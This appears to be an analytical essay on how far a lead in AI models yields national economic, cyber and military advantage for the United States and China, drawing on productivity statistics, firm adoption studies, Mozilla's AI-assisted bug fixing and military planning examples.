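If AI makes half of a process ten times faster, the whole process takes 55 per cent of the time it took before. The half that AI can't help with still takes 50 per cent, and the other half shrinks from 50 per cent to 5. Even an infinitely fast model would only bring the total down to 50. In general,

*time needed = (1 − p) + p ÷ s*

where *p* is the share of the original time that AI affects and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share.

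The formula also shows how much a better model helps. Suppose the leader's model makes its share of the work ten times faster and the follower's makes it only five times faster.

| Share of the process AI speeds up | Leader's time | Follower's time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 60% | 1.09 times faster |
| 90% | 19% | 28% | 1.5 times faster |
| 99% | 10.9% | 20.8% | 1.9 times faster |

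A model that is twice as fast barely helps the leader when AI does half the work, but it nearly doubles the leader's speed when AI does 99 per cent of it. So small effects today are weak evidence of how much a lead would matter if AI did almost all the work.

The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but they can get slower. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 300 million records of software work at 718 firms, which had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised programmers' productivity by more than they raised the firms' software output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. In a hypothetical case where writing and reviewing code each take five days, writing it ten times faster would cut the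 total from ten days to five and a half. If review then took seven days, the total would be seven and a half.

### What AI has added to the American economy

Most of AI's measured effect on American output (GDP) comes from building data centres and from rising share prices. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data centres and the equipment in them had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. Rising share prices made people richer and readier to spend, which brought the total to about 0.6 per cent. Neither figure includes gains from using AI. Furman thinks these are starting to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

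The buildout adds little to GDP because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Spending on data centres and computing rose above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that paid for imports, which count towards other countries' output. GDP is a poor guide to national power here because an imported chip can run American models for years.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better place to look for gains from using AI. It rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. The extra 0.7 points a year have made output per hour almost 5 per cent higher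 than it would have been at the earlier rate.

AI probably explains little of the increase in productivity growth. EIG, an American think tank, notes that growth sped up while AI investment was still quite small, though it thinks AI could be contributing now. Four Federal Reserve economists also find that most of the pickup came before generative AI spread, but they expect large and lasting effects later (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

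Philip Luck offers another explanation in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. During the pandemic, many firms kept workers they had little work for. When demand recovered, those firms could produce more without hiring, so output per hour rose without new technology. Luck found that the industries that had kept the most such workers later slowed the growth of their working hours the most. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries slowed the most. He also cites a Federal Reserve estimate that productivity grew only 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026, after removing the effect of working people and machines harder.

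Luck's industry data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about the models of late 2026. He argues that a real technology boom should speed up output growth, as the internet did in the late 1990s, while the recent productivity gains came from slower growth in hours worked. The most recent quarter fits this explanation less well, because output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. But one preliminary figure is not enough to show that he is wrong, and some of that output came from the data-centre boom.

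### What happens in firms that adopt AI

Well-run firms are more likely to adopt AI, so differences between firms that use it and firms that don't may reflect good management rather than AI. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) address this problem best, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. They matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the American firms' rate of AI adoption to predict the European firm's. A European firm's good management can't have caused its American counterparts to adopt AI, so this method comes closer to isolating the effect of AI itself. Across more than 12,000 firms, they found that adoption raised output per worker by 4 per cent without reducing employment. Medium and large firms got most of the benefit, and firms gained more if they also invested in training or in software and data.

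That gain is real, but small for a country. Firms that used AI produced about 34 per cent of American output in the sample, so a 4 per cent gain at each would give the whole economy a one-time productivity gain of about 1.4 per cent. The share was 52 per cent in Sweden and 22 per cent in Romania, so by the same arithmetic AI would have put Sweden only about 1.2 per cent further ahead. The study covers 2019 to 2024 and counts "big data analytics" as AI, so it mostly measures older tools than the ones people now argue about.

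Executives also report small effects. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 per cent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not changed productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that companies that had adopted AI more deeply did not consistently earn more revenue per employee, though struggling companies may have been keener to try it, which could hide a gain.

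### How far this falls short of the forecasts

The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* quotes two forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American total factor productivity, which accounts for machines as well as labour, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. In late 2025 Anthropic estimated that the models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. The table compares these forecasts with the growth a country would need to pull far ahead.

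| | Extra growth a year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's upper limit | 0.07 |
| What Yotzov and colleagues' executives expect | 0.5 |
| The whole rise in American productivity growth since 2019 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic's estimate | 1.8 |
| Lead needed for Sytsma's hundredfold income gap in 20 years | 26 |

Even if AI had caused the whole rise since 2019, its effect would be less than half of what Anthropic expects and about a fortieth of what Sytsma's most extreme outcomes require. Nobody has yet measured an effect of AI on a national economy large enough to let one country leave another behind.

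People who expect much larger gains have several explanations for the delay. One is that firms use AI widely but not for much. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey who used it regularly did so for an average of only an hour and a half a week. A European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, which the Council on Foreign Relations summarises, found that only 7 per cent used AI significantly. Firms most often blamed a lack of skills. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, call adoption in American firms "widespread but shallow". (Estimates of how many firms use it at all vary enormously. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026) put the American share at about 18 per cent at the end of 2025, probably because the survey it used covers a great many very small firms.)

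Firms also have to pay for training and new procedures before they gain anything, and some wait because next year's model may be better or cheaper. The statistics may also miss part of the benefit. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, note that the American national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to estimate its effect indirectly. Baslandze and colleagues found that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives believed they had made. Executives may notice improvements that haven't yet appeared in the accounts, or they may imagine them.

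All of this is plausible, but someone convinced of AI's benefits could blame any disappointing figure on a delay. A fair test would be to repeat Luck's comparison of industries with data from 2026 and 2027. If AI agents matter as much as Anthropic thinks, productivity should by then have risen fastest in the industries that use them most.

### How the United States and China put AI to use

American companies have put most of their money into computing. Furman estimates that the United States spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them. Most American firms that use AI rent it from other companies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, private investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. That twelvefold difference overstates the American lead because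 it leaves out spending by the Chinese government, which put an estimated $900 billion into AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade.

Beijing has put more emphasis on using AI. Its AI+ Initiative, launched in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, research and public services, and wants AI agents and devices to reach 70 per cent adoption by 2027. A factory could count towards that target by installing a chatbot it doesn't need, so where AI is used matters more than the adoption rate. Beijing also promotes "embodied intelligence", which means AI in robots and other machines. Dan Wang reports in Freedom Frequency that some Chinese researchers think combining AI with robots is a better route to general intelligence than concentrating on better models, though he doesn't know whether they are right.

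China has more machines for such AI to run. Graylin says it accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots. Many industrial robots repeat the same movement, so this is evidence of automation more than of AI. But a country with so many robots also has engineers who know how to install them and factories designed around them. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps both factories and data centres.

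In the United States, spending on factory construction fell by 22 per cent in a year, after adjusting for building costs. Private investment outside data centres and computing fell from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent of GDP. Furman argues that the extra demand from the AI boom pushes up interest rates, which makes borrowing for other kinds of building more expensive, though he doesn't say that AI caused the fall in factory construction.

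The most striking evidence for China's approach comes from online shopping. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese platform that in 2024 built AI into the software its sellers already used. Sellers got help with tasks such as product listings without having to choose a model or hire a programmer. Market Business News' *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers* reports that small sellers who used the tools spent less staff time on each order and had monthly sales 51.6 per cent higher than they would otherwise have had, judging by similar sellers who didn't use them.

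None of those sellers needed the best model of late 2026. Still, the result is weaker evidence about national strength than it seems. If a shopper buys a kettle from one seller instead of another because its description is better, the first seller gains a sale that the second loses, and China produces no more kettles. Higher sales also don't necessarily mean higher profits.

Nobody has measured AI's effect on output in the United States and China in the same way, so it is hard to say which country is using it better. China's shortage of chips limits how much AI its factories and offices can run at once. China also has high unemployment and weak consumer spending, according to Wang, so a factory that uses AI to make more may have to sell the extra goods abroad. Ding expects the United States to do better at spreading AI through its economy. The data on robots and factories suggest that it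 is more likely to do so in software and services than in manufacturing.

### Cyber operations

A lead in AI models strengthens a country fastest in hacking and cyber defense, because neither requires building anything physical. For example, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that developers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

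| How the April bugs came to light | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Mozilla's other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore found nearly three quarters of them. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, and some of those it has described were 15 or 20 years old. Only months earlier, developers of free software had mostly seen AI bug reports as a nuisance, because the reports looked right but were wrong. Better models changed that, and so did Mozilla's system for making a model prove each bug with a working test. Mozilla had built this system before it got Mythos Preview, so it only had to swap in the new model. A less prepared organisation would have benefited less from the same model, or benefited later.

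People soon became the bottleneck here too. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla describes long days spent keeping up. A browser maker can at least send most of its users a fix within days, but a water company may run its pumps on software whose maker went out of business years ago. A list of 300 flaws in that software would help an attacker more than it would help the company.

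Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, thinks defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", as TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) reports. He may well be right about Firefox. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser, so fixing one can stop the whole attack. Mythos Preview also repeatedly tried and failed to get round a barrier that Mozilla had added in earlier years. Mozilla plans to have AI check new code as developers add it. If that works, many flaws will never reach users, and an attacker with an equally good model will find few.

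Attackers are more likely to succeed against organisations that can't keep up with repairs. Anthropic forecast in June that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview would have 6 to 12 months to repair their software before similar models became common, while others might face such models before they had started repairs. The dangerous period could therefore last months for well-maintained software, but years for old equipment in hospitals and power stations, until someone replaces it.

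The defensive advantage can also last longer than the offensive one. Flaws that a country has fixed in its own systems stay fixed after its rivals get the same model, but it can no longer exploit a flaw in a rival's systems once the rival repairs it, unless its hackers are already inside.

There is little public evidence of what states have done with AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic has since said that China's armed forces are buying DeepSeek models for offensive cyber operations, but it describes no results. Anthropic also wants the US government to take a harder line on China, and it can detect misuse of its own models far more easily than misuse of other companies' models. Governments rarely disclose successful attacks, especially ones they carried out,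 so the lack of public evidence about American operations doesn't mean that there are none. It is reasonable to conclude that states already use AI for hacking, but nobody outside those governments knows how much more they achieve with it.

### Weapons and military planning

Anthropic's claim that a government could field new targeting or drone abilities within weeks is plausible when the drones already exist and only need new software. If an update hypothetically takes ten weeks to write and four to test, AI that writes it ten times faster would cut the total from 14 weeks to five. A new missile would be sped up proportionally less. If it hypothetically takes three years to design, three to test, and four to build a factory and deliver the first batch, designing it ten times faster would cut the total from ten years to 7.3.

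Better simulations might shorten the tests as well, but no public study has measured how much time AI saves in developing a real weapon. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These purchases show what the military wants, but not whether the swarms would work in a war.

The evidence on planning is only slightly better. The American military reportedly used an old version of Claude to plan operations against Iran, which suggests that AI is already useful to planners but doesn't show how much faster or better it made the planning. Graylin says the model was old because approval was slow and because safeguards that Anthropic builds into its ordinary products had to be removed. He says Chinese agencies face far fewer such delays, but offers no figures.

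If he is right, slow approval could cancel the American lead in models. Suppose the United States gets a model seven months before China does, but needs 12 months to approve it for military use while China needs three. China would then have an equally good model in service two months earlier. Washington could fix this delay more easily than China could fix its shortage of chips, since the delay comes from American rules. But some of the testing is needed, and an army that skips it may discover a model's faults in battle.

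Soldiers also have to learn to fight differently. Daniels and Chang give the example of Blitzkrieg in their paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Germany's opponents also had motor vehicles and radios, but the German army gained its advantage largely by using them together in a new way. An army can buy a drone swarm in a year, but its officers may need several years of exercises to learn what it is useful for.

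Daniels and Chang also argue that a major invention changes which of a country's existing assets matter. Railways, for example, favoured countries that had the raw materials for steel. If AI makes weapons cheap to design, and rivals get similar models within a year of each other, factories and trained crews will matter more. China has the advantage in factories. The robot-built factories that Aschenbrenner imagines would remove the limit set by existing ones, but there is little sign of them in American industry so far. US manufacturing output per hour grew at an annual rate of just 0.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.
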